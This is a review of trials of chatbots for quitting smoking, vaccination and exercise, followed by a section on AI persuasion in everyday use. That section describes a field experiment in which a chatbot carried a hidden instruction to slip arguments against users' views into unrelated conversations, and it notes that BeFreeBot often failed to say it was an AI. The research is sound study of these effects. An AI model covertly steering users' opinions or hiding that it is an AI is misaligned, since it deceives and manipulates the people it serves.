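QuitBot, an American chatbot, began with scripted replies and later added a language model. *Conversational Chatbot for Cigarette Smoking Cessation* (2024) describes the four years its developers spent on it, during which they studied 63 hours of transcripts from existing programmes. QuitBot has a short conversation with the user every day for 42 days, on subjects ranging from reasons for quitting to recovering from a relapse.

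In a pilot trial, QuitBot's developers compared it with SmokefreeTXT, the US National Cancer Institute's text-message programme. The result they highlight covers only people who saw all 42 days of the programme and answered the survey at three months. Among them, 63% of the 62 QuitBot users reported not smoking for the previous 30 days, compared with 38.5% of the 117 SmokefreeTXT users.

Analysing only the people who finished can undo the benefit of random assignment. Texts arrive without any effort from the recipient, but QuitBot users have to take part in a conversation, and those who did so for 42 days may have been unusually determined. The conversations took place on Facebook Messenger, which sometimes blocked some users' access, and the most motivated users may have been the most likely to come back.

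The pilot didn't test a language model either. Users had complained that QuitBot couldn't answer their questions, so after the pilot the developers wrote a library of 11,000 questions and answers. They connected a version of GPT-3.5 to answer questions the library didn't cover, and moved QuitBot to its own app.

The full trial compared QuitBot with SmokefreeTXT among 1,647 smokers and followed them for a year, according to Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center's *An Innovative Conversational Agent (Quitbot) for Smoking Cessation*. The registry lists the trial as completed, but it had no published results as of early December 2026.

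### Chatbots that write their own replies

In early 2025, Abroms and colleagues tested BeFreeBot, a chatbot that used GPT-4o to write every reply. They gave it official guidance on quitting and told it to act as an empathetic counsellor, ask follow-up questions and keep each message under 50 words. The participants were 23 American smokers recruited through an online marketplace for paid tasks. They had to set a quit date within a week, even if they didn't want to quit. They also received one or two automated texts a day from an existing programme, and could text BeFreeBot on a separate number.

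After four weeks, 7 of the 23 participants (30%) said they had not smoked in the past week; the four who didn't reply were counted as smokers. With so few people, the underlying rate could be from about 15% to 50%. The study had no control group, no biological test and no later follow-up. The automated texts, the quit date or the payments might account for the result, so it isn't evidence that the chatbot helped anyone quit.

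The pilot is more informative about how people used the chatbot. Sixteen of the 23 texted it at least once, and four of them sent between 30 and 96 messages. On average, though, people texted it on only four of the 30 days. Seven of the 19 who answered the final survey preferred an AI counsellor to a human one.

BeFreeBot mostly followed its instructions. None of its 328 replies contradicted the official guidance, and only four strayed from the subject of smoking. However, it introduced itself as an AI counsellor in only 7 of 16 conversations, although it had been told to start that way. The participants already knew from the consent form that it was an AI, but members of the public using it might not.

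Liu, Calle and colleagues tested Aipaca, a chatbot that used GPT-4 to work through the 5As, with 29 American smokers. Before the study, Aipaca scored 81% on a certification exam for tobacco counsellors (the pass mark is 70%). Each smoker had one session of about half an hour and answered the same questions before and after it.

| Average rating | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the health risks (0–100) | 82.6 | 86.2 |
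| Knowledge of ways to quit (0–100) | 56.9 | 76.9 |
| Confidence in being able to quit (1–7) | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Readiness to quit (10-point scale) | 5.8 | 6.8 |

The participants thought they already knew the risks of smoking, and they gained much more from learning how to quit. This fits the idea that many smokers need practical help more than another warning. But the Aipaca study had no control group, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone stopped smoking.

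The transcripts show Aipaca, a language-model chatbot, using motivational interviewing techniques. When one participant said that stress made him want to smoke, Aipaca replied that this was common and asked whether the stress came from work, family or something else. Another participant began with very short answers but later explained in detail how work and family troubles had ended a month without cigarettes.

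People disagreed about Aipaca's manner. One person compared it to "a helicopter mom", while another wanted it to be stricter. A third said that a chatbot brings "zero social pressure or consequences" if a person doesn't follow through. This lack of pressure also made it easier for some people to talk to, because it didn't judge them. Smokers who hide their lapses from a counsellor might tell a chatbot about them, but they might also find a promise to a chatbot easier to break.

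### Trials that have yet to report

Two Hong Kong trials should provide much better evidence on language models. Both are part of "Quit to Win", a yearly quitting contest, and give smokers 12 weeks of chatbot support on WhatsApp. Neither had published results as of early December 2026.

| | Quit to Win 2025 (NCT06914492) | Quit to Win 2026 (NCT07649044) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,094 | 998 planned |
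| Who writes the chatbot's messages | GPT-4o or a newer model | GPT-4o or a newer model |
| Comparison group | Brief advice and help with booking a quitting service | The same, plus 12 weeks of messages from a human counsellor |
| Question | Does the chatbot raise the verified quit rate? | Does the chatbot do about as well as the counsellor? |
| Expected completion | June 2027 | June 2028 |

The University of Hong Kong's *Real-time Smoking Cessation Instant Messaging Support* describes a 2025 trial that will measure what a chatbot adds to ordinary services. Both groups get advice and help with booking, so the chatbot should be the only difference between them.

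The 2026 trial will compare software with a person directly. The University of Hong Kong's *Promoting Smoking Cessation in the Community Via "Quit to Win" Contest 2026* describes it as a non-inferiority trial. In such a trial, researchers decide beforehand how much worse the new treatment could be and still be acceptable, then check whether the results rule out a bigger shortfall. For example, if the limit were 4 percentage points and the data showed that the chatbot was at most 3 points worse than the counsellor, the chatbot would count as non-inferior. That would not prove that the two are equal. It would also be weak evidence that the chatbot helps people quit if the human support doesn't work, though the 2017 trial suggests that it does.

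People are already using chatbots to try to quit smoking, without waiting for these results. Abroms and colleagues report that more than 40,000 people have used a ChatGPT-based chatbot that the World Health Organization launched in April 2024 to help people quit.

### Wrong advice, dropout and privacy

Advice about quitting can be accurate but still poor because it is incomplete. In late 2023, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 short descriptions of 12 imaginary smokers, written in Chinese, and asked for its advice. It recommended medication to all of them. Half were adolescents, for whom the guideline advises caution, but GPT-4 never mentioned this. It also didn't suggest stronger nicotine replacement for any of the four smokers who were severely dependent. A heavy smoker who uses too weak a patch may go back to cigarettes and conclude that patches don't work.

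The advice was also inconsistent. Xie and colleagues asked six common questions ten times each and measured how far the answers overlapped:

overlap = points that appear in both answers ÷ points that appear in either

The typical overlap for GPT-4 was 0.5, the same as for two answers that make six points each and share four of them (4 shared points ÷ 8 different points in all). Two smokers who asked the same question could therefore have got quite different help, though the variation is harmless if every answer includes the essentials.

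Newer models have since replaced this version of GPT-4. Giving a chatbot official guidance also seems to help. BeFreeBot recommended medication in 14 of its 16 conversations, while ChatGPT-based chatbots in an earlier study by the same team recommended nicotine replacement in only about half of their replies. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a chatbot has more chances to recommend medication in a conversation than in a single reply. Some of the people who judged BeFreeBot's replies had helped build it, so an independent check would be more convincing.

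Dropout is a problem for every kind of quitting support. Liu, Calle and colleagues cite rates of 14% to 80% in chatbot trials, but also a US telephone service where half of the smokers dropped out during treatment. Some people may stop using a chatbot because they have quit smoking and no longer need it. Several Aipaca users wanted it to contact them if they stopped messaging. Such reminders might bring back a smoker who has lapsed, but they would annoy someone who has chosen to stop using the chatbot, so they need to be easy to turn off. BeFreeBot's users could end all messages by texting "STOP", and two of the 23 did.

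People can reveal a lot about themselves when they talk to a chatbot about quitting. Aipaca's users talked about a heart condition, family troubles and stress at work. Even the fact that someone smokes is sensitive if an insurer charges smokers more. In the BeFreeBot pilot, staff read every conversation at least twice a week to look for harmful advice, and participants were told this in the consent form. A service with many thousands of users could not have people read everything, and its users might be less frank if it did. But if nobody reads the conversations, a chatbot could give the same bad advice about medication for months before anyone noticed.

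## Trials of chatbots for vaccination and other health choices

Vaccination is easier to study than quitting smoking because it takes only a visit or two and clinics record it. Some parents need facts and others only need help booking an appointment, so it matters both whether a chatbot worked and why.

### A chatbot for parents in 180 school classes

*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot in China in early 2024. HPV (human papillomavirus) causes almost all cervical cancer. Most Chinese families pay for the vaccine themselves, at $48 to $183 a dose, and by 2022 fewer than 5% of girls aged 9 to 14 had received it. The chatbot used GPT-4 and looked up its answers in a database that public health experts had checked. The database covered safety, prices, common rumours, where to get the vaccine and how to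 book.

The researchers recruited 3,304 parents of unvaccinated girls, mostly aged 12 to 15, from 180 classes in ten schools. They randomly assigned whole classes, 90 to the chatbot and 90 to usual care. If they had assigned parents individually, those with the chatbot could have passed the link to others in the class. Assigning whole classes reduces this problem, though girls from different classes could still talk to each other.

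Assigning classes also makes a trial less precise, because parents in the same class tend to resemble one another. Researchers allow for this with a formula:

design effect = 1 + (parents per class − 1) × similarity within classes

Similarity between parents in the same class runs from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). In this trial it was 0.113, with about 15 parents per class. This gave a design effect of about 2.6, so the 2,671 parents in the final analysis provided about as much information as 1,000 individually assigned parents. That was still plenty to detect the difference in bookings.

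| After two weeks | Chatbot (1,294 parents) | Usual care (1,377 parents) |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated | 17 (1.3%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Appointment booked | 75 (5.8%) | 24 (1.7%) |
| Either of these | 92 (7.1%) | 25 (1.8%) |
| Parent consulted a health professional about the vaccine | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Parent willing to vaccinate (before the trial) | 70.9% (74.3%) | 68.1% (72.1%) |

The table leaves out 633 parents whom the researchers lost track of or couldn't match between surveys. Counting them all as having neither booked nor vaccinated lowers the two main figures to 5.7% and 1.5%, so the missing parents are unlikely to explain the result.

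Most of the difference comes from bookings, which parents reported themselves, while official records confirmed the vaccinations. About 19 parents would need to be given the chatbot to get one more vaccination or booking, and about 80 to get one more vaccination within the two weeks. Counting bookings is reasonable because many parents wanted a version of the vaccine with a waiting list of six months or more. But two weeks is too short to show how many of the 75 kept their appointments. The chatbot may also have led some parents to book in March when they would otherwise have booked in June. A longer comparison could have settled this, but the researchers gave the usual-care parents the chatbot once the study ended, as their ethical rules required.

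### Information, argument or a prompt

The chatbot could have increased bookings in three ways. It gave parents better information, and their average score on a ten-question test rose from 6.3 to 7.1, while the usual-care group's barely changed. It could also tailor its arguments to each parent's worries, and 89% of users asked about safety or side effects. Finally, the researchers sent the chatbot group, but not the usual-care group, a link every four days, which may have reminded parents to book.

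Willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, and almost three-quarters of the parents had been willing from the start. This suggests that the chatbot mostly helped willing parents to act. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Hou and colleagues counted "willing" and "strongly willing" parents together and so could have missed a change from one to the other. The doctors and nurses whom the chatbot's users consulted may also deserve some of the credit.

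One plausible explanation is that people were prompted to act. *Vaccine communication* (Nan, 2026) describes how cost, transport and clinic hours can stop people who favour a vaccine from getting it. It also cites a systematic review in which reminders and on-site vaccination raised coverage.

What the comparison group receives determines which explanations a trial can rule out.

| Comparison group | What could explain a better result with the chatbot |
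|---|---|
| Usual care, or a waiting list | Information, tailored argument or prompts |
| A leaflet with the same facts, read for the same time | Tailored argument, or conversation itself |
| Equally frequent messages with general facts | Tailored argument or tailored practical help |
| Equally frequent prompts, chosen at random | Tailoring |

Trials in this area commonly compare people who have a chatbot with people on a waiting list for it. Wong, Chan and colleagues (2025) did this with South Asian adults in *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*. Their app also connected users to trained research assistants, so any benefit could come from the software, the assistants or simply being contacted.

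One way to separate all three explanations is to add one ingredient at a time. The figures below are invented.

| Group of 1,000 parents | Parents who book | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 20 | |
| Reminders with a booking link | 45 | 25, from the prompt |
| The same, plus a leaflet | 55 | 10, from information |
| The same reminders, plus a chatbot with the leaflet's facts | 70 | 15, from tailored conversation |

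Researchers who compared only the first and last groups would credit the chatbot with all 50 extra bookings, although the conversation accounts for 15 of them. But a trial would need about 4,000 parents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain from the conversation.

### Chatbots against leaflets

The second comparison in the first of these tables comes from *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom whose children were or might be unvaccinated against HPV. On average, the parents rated their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

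A week later, some of the parents read a web page of about 600 to 700 words on the vaccine from their own government. Others talked to GPT-4o, which had been given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. One version of the chatbot wrote in its usual style, and another wrote in a chattier style with no more than three sentences per message. These three groups had to spend at least three minutes on the task. A fourth group saw no message.

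| Effect on intention, compared with no message | Straight afterwards | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| Government web page | 0.53 SD | 0.17 SD |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 SD | No clear effect |
| Chatbot, short replies | 0.33 SD | No clear effect |

The standard chatbot had a medium-sized effect compared with no intervention, but no advantage over an existing web page, although parents chose to spend over a minute longer with the chatbot. The same conversations could therefore be reported as a success or a failure, depending on the comparison.

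The 45-day results are weaker evidence that the web page's effect lasted longer than the chatbots', because the table compares each of them only with the no-message group. None of the three increased reported vaccinations or clicks on a booking link. By day 45, only 82 parents across all four groups had reported that their child was vaccinated, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

A larger American trial also found no clear difference between a chatbot and a brochure. In *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, 7,368 people who had unvaccinated children or no children yet either talked to GPT-4 Turbo about the vaccine, read a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or talked to the AI about something unrelated. The vaccine conversation raised intentions to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points out of 100, and the brochure raised them by 8.0.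 For daughters the figures were 7.7 and 5.5. Neither gap was statistically significant.

The chatbot more often produced increases of over 30 points, so it could be useful for a minority of parents whose questions a brochure doesn't answer. However, the researchers didn't plan this analysis in advance. Only 0.4% of the chatbot's 15,559 claims were medically inaccurate.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the experiments in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters. The AI's advantage there seemed to come largely from how many facts it could supply in a few minutes, and a good leaflet also contains many facts. It is less clear why a list of facts did so little in the experiments on recent shootings. Perhaps people who suspect a plot have a particular objection that a list won't address, while many parents haven't read much about HPV.

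### What makes a comparison fair

An earlier American trial found that a GPT-4 chatbot did better than a CDC brochure. Sehgal and colleagues point out that parents in that trial spent much longer with the chatbot, and that the researchers measured intentions in the same session. Requiring equal time removes one possible explanation for the chatbot's success, but it may also hide a real benefit. If parents will talk to a chatbot for ten minutes but only glance at a leaflet, a health service would want to count that in the chatbot's favour. In TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?*, Sehgal questions whether every hesitant parent would spend three minutes on the CDC's page.

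In the Chinese trial, where parents were free to use the chatbot as they chose, 81% of those offered it are known to have used it. They typically logged in once, and half of the sessions lasted less than 2.9 minutes, so three minutes was a realistic length for a conversation. Nobody measured how long similar parents would have spent on a leaflet.

The right comparison for a chatbot trial depends on what the clinic already offers. A trial against usual care can show a clinic that offers parents nothing whether a chatbot with reminders is worth having, but a clinic that already sends out a good leaflet needs to know what the chatbot would add. Companies selling chatbots have a reason to prefer trials against usual care, which are likely to show a larger benefit.

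*A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, by Xia, Song and Zhu (2025), makes a sensible comparison but settles little because its outcome measure is weak. Sixty students in China rated the persuasiveness of HPV vaccine messages on 17 themes, some written by people and others by GPT-4. GPT-4's messages scored higher on four themes, including side effects and misconceptions about the vaccine. The human messages scored higher only on how convenient it is to get vaccinated, and with 17 tests, one difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The students answered a single question about how persuasive each message seemed, and the study didn't measure whether they changed their minds. They also couldn't reply to the messages, so the study didn't test how well GPT-4 persuades in conversation.

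### Motivational interviewing for reluctant adults

A chatbot that draws out people's own reasons might do better than one that argues. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with 177 adults in Hong Kong who were reluctant to have COVID-19 vaccines, in *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*. Most had already received three doses, often because the government or an employer required them.

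Each week for five weeks, one group worked through an hour-long online lesson and discussed it with Auricle, a chatbot that used motivational interviewing. The other group received weekly links to government websites and took the same quizzes. This is a stronger comparison than usual care, but the first group received both the lessons and the chatbot, so the trial can't separate their effects.

The assistant had no clear effect on vaccine hesitancy, the trial's primary outcome. Readiness to be vaccinated, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 2.7 to 4.5 with the assistant and from 2.4 to 3.1 without it. Six months later the two groups were almost level, at 3.6 and 3.4. Trust in the government's vaccine information also rose at first and then partly fell back. One of the five lessons was about the government's own efforts during the pandemic, which may explain that rise better than the counselling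 does. The researchers removed extreme scores before their analysis, and the difference in readiness only just reached statistical significance (*P* = 0.048).

In interviews, some participants said that the worst of the pandemic was over and they saw no need for another dose. A chatbot may have no good reason to change that judgement about risk. Others complained that Auricle's conversations were long and repetitive. Programmers had laid out the structure of its dialogues in advance, so the result may be weak evidence of how a newer language model would do.

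### Vaccinations confirmed a year later

The vaccination trial with the best measure and longest follow-up used no language model. In *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a trial with 374 people in Hong Kong aged 65 or over, who could get a free vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a bacterial infection that can cause pneumonia. Both groups heard from a chatbot once a month for four sessions. The comparison group got a three-minute video of a doctor explaining the risks and the vaccine. For the other group, the chatbot adapted each session to the person's answers:

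1. It asked whether they intended to have the vaccine in the next year, and whether they planned to have it in the next month.
2. People with no intention of having it saw a video about the danger of the disease.
3. People who intended to but had no immediate plan saw a video about safety, in which vaccinated older people described mild side effects.
4. People who were ready got the addresses and opening hours of nearby hospitals, and ticked a box to say when and where they would go.
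5. Everyone could ask questions, which the software answered by matching keywords to a list of prepared replies.

A year after the last session, 29.4% of the people given the adaptive chatbot had been vaccinated and had sent in a receipt, compared with 18.7% of the others. The difference was 10.7 percentage points, though the true figure could plausibly be from 2 to 19.

Both groups received basic facts and regular messages, so neither explains the difference. It could come from matching the video to the person, answering questions immediately or helping people plan the visit. Help with planning would fit the petition experiments, in which concrete plans were among the best ways to get people to act.

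A related study did use a language model. In *Effectiveness, Usability, and Acceptability of ChatGPT With Retrieval-Augmented Generation (SIV-ChatGPT)*, Wang, Tsang and colleagues (2025) gave 45 older people in Hong Kong a month's access to a chatbot that answered questions about flu vaccination. Within three months, 15 of them had been vaccinated, compared with 8 of 55 people in a separate survey. Again, everyone counted as vaccinated had a receipt.

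But the researchers didn't assign people to these groups at random. The first group had agreed to try a chatbot about flu vaccination, while the second had agreed only to answer questions about their health. The chatbot group had an extra telephone survey after a month, which might have reminded them to book. These differences could account for much of the gap, so the study is mainly a reason to run a proper trial.

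A chatbot's effect may also depend on how much effort the health choice takes. Sehgal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on bowel cancer screening, in which a language-model chatbot made people more willing to do a stool test but no more willing to have a colonoscopy.

### Coaching for exercise, diet and alcohol

Exercise has to continue week after week, so it is more like quitting smoking than getting vaccinated. It is also easy to measure, since a watch can count steps without relying on anyone's memory.

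The trial that best separates a prompt from tailoring is the one in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, by Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), mostly from Google. It used one-way messages, not conversations, and people wrote most of them. The researchers enrolled 13,463 American users of Fitbit activity trackers who said they averaged fewer than 8,000 steps a day. One group got no messages from the study. The others got one a day, from the same collection of about 155, in one of three ways:

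- at random
- by fixed rules, based on a survey at the start about what stopped the person from exercising
- by an algorithm that learned which kinds of message worked, and whether to send them in the morning or the afternoon

The algorithm scored each message by what the person did next:

score = (steps in the next 24 hours − usual steps) ÷ usual steps

If someone who usually took 6,000 steps took 6,600 after a message about planning, that message scored 0.1. The algorithm chose each person's later messages using scores from many users and data on that person's recent activity.

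| Extra daily steps with the learning algorithm | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with no messages | 296 | 210 |
| Compared with random messages | 218 | No clear difference |
| Compared with fixed rules | 238 | No clear difference |

The first column implies that random messages added only about 80 steps a day (296 − 218), so most of the early gain came from choosing the message and the time well. By the second month, which the researchers had chosen as the main test, it was unclear whether this choice still made a difference. The fixed rules did no better than random choice even at the start. Asking people once about their obstacles was apparently a poor guide to what would get them walking on a given day.

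An extra 210 steps is about two minutes' walking. Lee and colleagues argue that small gains like this can matter across a large population. That may be true if the gains last, but the trial ended after 60 days.

Studies of language-model coaches are much smaller. *Bloom* (2025) describes a four-week randomized study of an exercise app with 54 people, in which the comparison group used the same app without the language model. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that surveys showed substantial changes in how participants thought about exercise. With so few people, the study could have detected only a large difference in activity.

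In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), 13 people tried three versions of a GPT-4o exercise coach over six weeks. Participants struggled to tell the versions apart and often rated the one without empathy as more useful, yet their step counts rose more on average with the empathetic ones. With 13 people, that difference could easily be chance, and everyone had a coach, so the study can't show whether coaching itself helped. The paper also cites a review of 19 trials of older chatbots, which added an average of 735 steps a day, so a language-model coach has to improve on simpler software as well as on having no coach.

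The earlier studies on alcohol and diet that they review are better evidence of whether people liked the software than of whether it helped. People who discussed their heavy drinking with an empathetic on-screen character found it more human and easier to accept, but the researchers didn't track their motivation over time. After a seven-day test of SlimeMe, a weight-management chatbot, users called it exciting and engaging, but a week is too short to show whether they will keep weight off.

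### Who left and who never joined

In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, 72 parents in the two chatbot groups opened the main survey but left before giving their final rating, compared with 20 in the other two groups. Those who left were slightly more hesitant about vaccines at the start. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically, which works only if the people who left resembled those who stayed in relevant ways. In the larger American trial, about as many people left the brochure group (14%) as the chatbot group (12%), so people may leave in response to attempts to persuade them as much as to talking to a machine.

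The trials also left some people out. The pneumococcal trial excluded people who didn't have WhatsApp, were blind or deaf, or had dementia. Some rural parents in the Chinese trial had trouble logging in. The Fitbit analysis covered only 7,711 of the 13,463 people enrolled, 86% of them women, and all of them already owned a step-counting device.

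## Field studies and observation of AI persuasion in ordinary use

In most of the experiments and health trials, researchers chose the subject that people discussed with a chatbot. In ordinary use, people open a chatbot to plan a trip or fix a spreadsheet, and they may never mention the subject on which someone hopes to influence them. Persuasion then depends on what the chatbot writes, how many people read it and whether they change their minds. Evidence about one of these is often a poor guide to the others. For example, fake accounts can publish ten thousand posts that nobody reads.

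### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez and colleagues measured all three in a field experiment reported in November 2026. They built a chatbot platform much like ChatGPT, with web search and a voice mode, and emailed invitations to almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 people enrolled. To get them used to the chatbot, the researchers paid them for four weeks to use it for tasks such as planning trips and looking up economic data. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups.

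| Group | People | For eight weeks | In the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | A chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the person's view | A chat about autumn |
| Overt | 632 | The same chatbot without the instruction | A chat in which an AI openly argued against the person's view |
| Control | 1,106 | The same chatbot without the instruction | A chat about autumn |

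All three groups earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject they liked.

The researchers chose universal basic income to give the hidden persuasion a good chance of working. Elected officials seldom discuss it, so many Americans have no firm opinion on it, and it is relevant to everyday subjects such as jobs and money. The researchers instructed the chatbot to raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. If an opponent of the policy asked how to budget after losing a job, the chatbot might add that regular payments to everyone would help people in that position.

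| Effect towards the side the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to basic income | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Share "voting" for that side | 1 pp | 21 pp |

The last row shows people's answers about a $1,500 monthly payment, counted as votes in a referendum. The stealth effect on these votes could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the right one. The effect on attitudes was only just distinguishable from zero (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07), and Velez and colleagues compare it to the small effect of campaign adverts on how much people like a candidate.

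The persuasion didn't clearly build up over time either. The researchers also asked about basic income in seven weekly surveys and found no detectable effect in any of them.

### Why the hidden persuasion did so little

This is partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to argue. These are averages per person in the stealth group over the eight weeks.

| Conversations | Number per person |
|---|---|
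| All conversations | 65 |
| With an opening for basic income | About 18 |
| In which the chatbot mentioned basic income | 2.2 |
| In which it argued the side it was assigned | 1.2 |

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Some of these mentions didn't count as arguing the assigned side, because the chatbot hedged. When it was assigned to oppose the policy, it often began by describing the benefits.

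After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had come across the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had seen at least one mention. The researchers estimate that it would have taken another 11 weeks to reach that many people without these additions.

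The chatbot would have had even fewer chances to persuade people on other subjects. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems and 4.5% for everyday questions about money and work.

To test whether rarity alone explained the result, the researchers estimated the effect on people who received the persuasion, using the same adjustment as in the quitting app example. The instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the AI argued the assigned side by about 51 percentage points. This is lower than 60% because it excludes people who saw only a hedged mention.

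effect on those exposed = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. If the hidden messages had been just as persuasive but rarer, the whole stealth group would have moved by about 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD, five times as much as it did. Rarity therefore accounts for roughly a twofold difference between the two kinds of persuasion, and the remaining fivefold difference has some other cause.

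The most likely reason is that a passing remark persuades much less than a sustained argument. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that named basic income totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. This fits the evidence that AI persuades largely by supplying a lot of information, because two sentences have room for one or two claims at most.

Timing also matters. The researchers measured the overt conversation's effect as soon as it ended, but a stealth participant might have read the last remark about basic income weeks before being surveyed. Among the 24% of respondents who had talked about something relevant in the day before the final survey, the estimated effect on those exposed was 0.14 SD, about twice the overall figure but still well short of 0.36. This fits with the effect fading, but it is only suggestive because people weren't randomly assigned to have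 such a conversation.

The overt conversation's effect may have faded too. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the stealth effect was so small. In the experiments with champion debaters, about 85% of the AI's effect had disappeared after most of a year. The tenfold gap was therefore measured when the overt method had its greatest advantage, and the difference in people's beliefs might have been much smaller a few months later.

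The choice of models doesn't seem to be the problem. Participants could use DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5, and in a separate survey experiment, a single conversation with either model changed attitudes to basic income substantially (by 0.56 and 0.82 SD, respectively).

Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to defend social media's effects on mental health or to be balanced. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD more than the balanced one. The difference fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and close to zero after nine. A hidden aim can evidently work if people spend a whole conversation on the subject, but here the researchers had to pay them to do that.

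Velez and colleagues used participants' chats from the first four weeks to predict how often the chatbot would have an opportunity to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted opportunities went on to have 1.9 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.8 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. One possible reason is that people who often discuss the economy have firmer views about it.

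### What the users noticed

Although the stealth chatbot was restrained, people in that group said more often than the control group that it felt biased and seemed to be trying to persuade them (differences of 0.12 and 0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (both by 0.11 SD). These differences are small, but larger than the hidden instruction's effect on the attitudes it was meant to change. People noticed the overt chatbot's aim far more.

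The stealth group's opinion of the chatbot changed more than their behaviour. They sent about as many messages as the other participants and trusted the platform about as much. The weekly payments may have kept them using it, whereas a dissatisfied user of a commercial chatbot can quickly switch to another.

A company that wanted a bigger effect could tell its chatbot to raise politics more often or argue harder, but either would be easier to notice, and users might like the replies less. The researchers used a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a reply, to compare stealth and overt replies to the same messages. The stealth reply scored higher 67% of the time.

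### Would a determined company do better or worse?

Several features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Participants earned money for having ten conversations a week, and the researchers prompted them to discuss economics. Few of them are likely to have heard the opposing side, since basic income was not a major issue in the news. On a subject like abortion, or in a presidential race, there would probably be fewer opportunities to persuade people and a smaller effect.

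Other features of the study may have reduced the effect. The chatbot's instruction allowed it only a sentence or two. The researchers didn't retrain the model to be more persuasive, though Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that post-training can raise persuasiveness considerably. Participants had used the chatbot for only a month, and their consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive material. A company could also make its chatbot favour slanted websites in its searches, which the study didn't test.

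The sample leaned Democratic and was more interested in politics than the average voter, which may have affected the results. The experiment is good evidence that one discreet change to a chatbot's instructions has little effect over two months, but weaker evidence about what a company could do over several years by retraining its models.

### How often people discuss politics with a chatbot

The paid participants may have talked about politics more or less than other people do, so records of ordinary use are a useful check. The best records come from Anthropic, which can sort Claude users' conversations by subject. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations from one week in late September.

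| What the conversation involved | Share | Number in 250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | About 14,400 |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | About 1,300 |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | About 25 |
| A request that broke Anthropic's election rules | 0.002% | About 5 |

The first row covers anything that touches on politics, including help with government services. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* used a narrower definition and found that about 0.5% of American conversations in April and May 2026 were about politics, roughly the same share as home furnishing. Nearly half of those political conversations ended in an explanation, and only 3% in advice or a recommendation.

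People discuss politics with AI more around elections. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that held them later, and estimated that a primary increased the share of political conversations by about 20%. The general election had a much larger effect. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the share in late September. Anthropic had put election-related activity at just over 1% of use in the weeks before the 2024 presidential election. The 2024 figure covers several weeks and more of the company's products, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the difference is consistent with growing use.

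These figures count conversations rather than people, and one user might start many conversations on the same topic, as a reader commenting at Free Systems pointed out. They also cover only Claude, whose users may differ from those of other chatbots. The tiny share of rule-breaking requests does not measure harm, because a single request can produce hundreds of posts for other people to read.

Most of these users were looking for information, but information can change votes too. People who had used AI to research their ballots told the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it let them vote with more confidence. One Californian turned to Claude because he felt overwhelmed by the 61 candidates for governor. In the same report, Velez warned that chatbots probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their positions are easier to find. Some campaigns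 have begun publishing material in formats that chatbots are more likely to draw on, such as bullet points. If this works, a voter could get a slanted answer even though neither she nor the chatbot's maker wanted one.

### How many people will talk to a persuader

Someone who asks a chatbot about a ballot has already raised the subject, but a campaign that wants to start the conversation has a harder job. Of 8,000 people, only 73 (0.9%) were willing to discuss politics with an AI, according to *Science* magazine's August 2026 news feature on AI persuasion. *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, repeats the figure.

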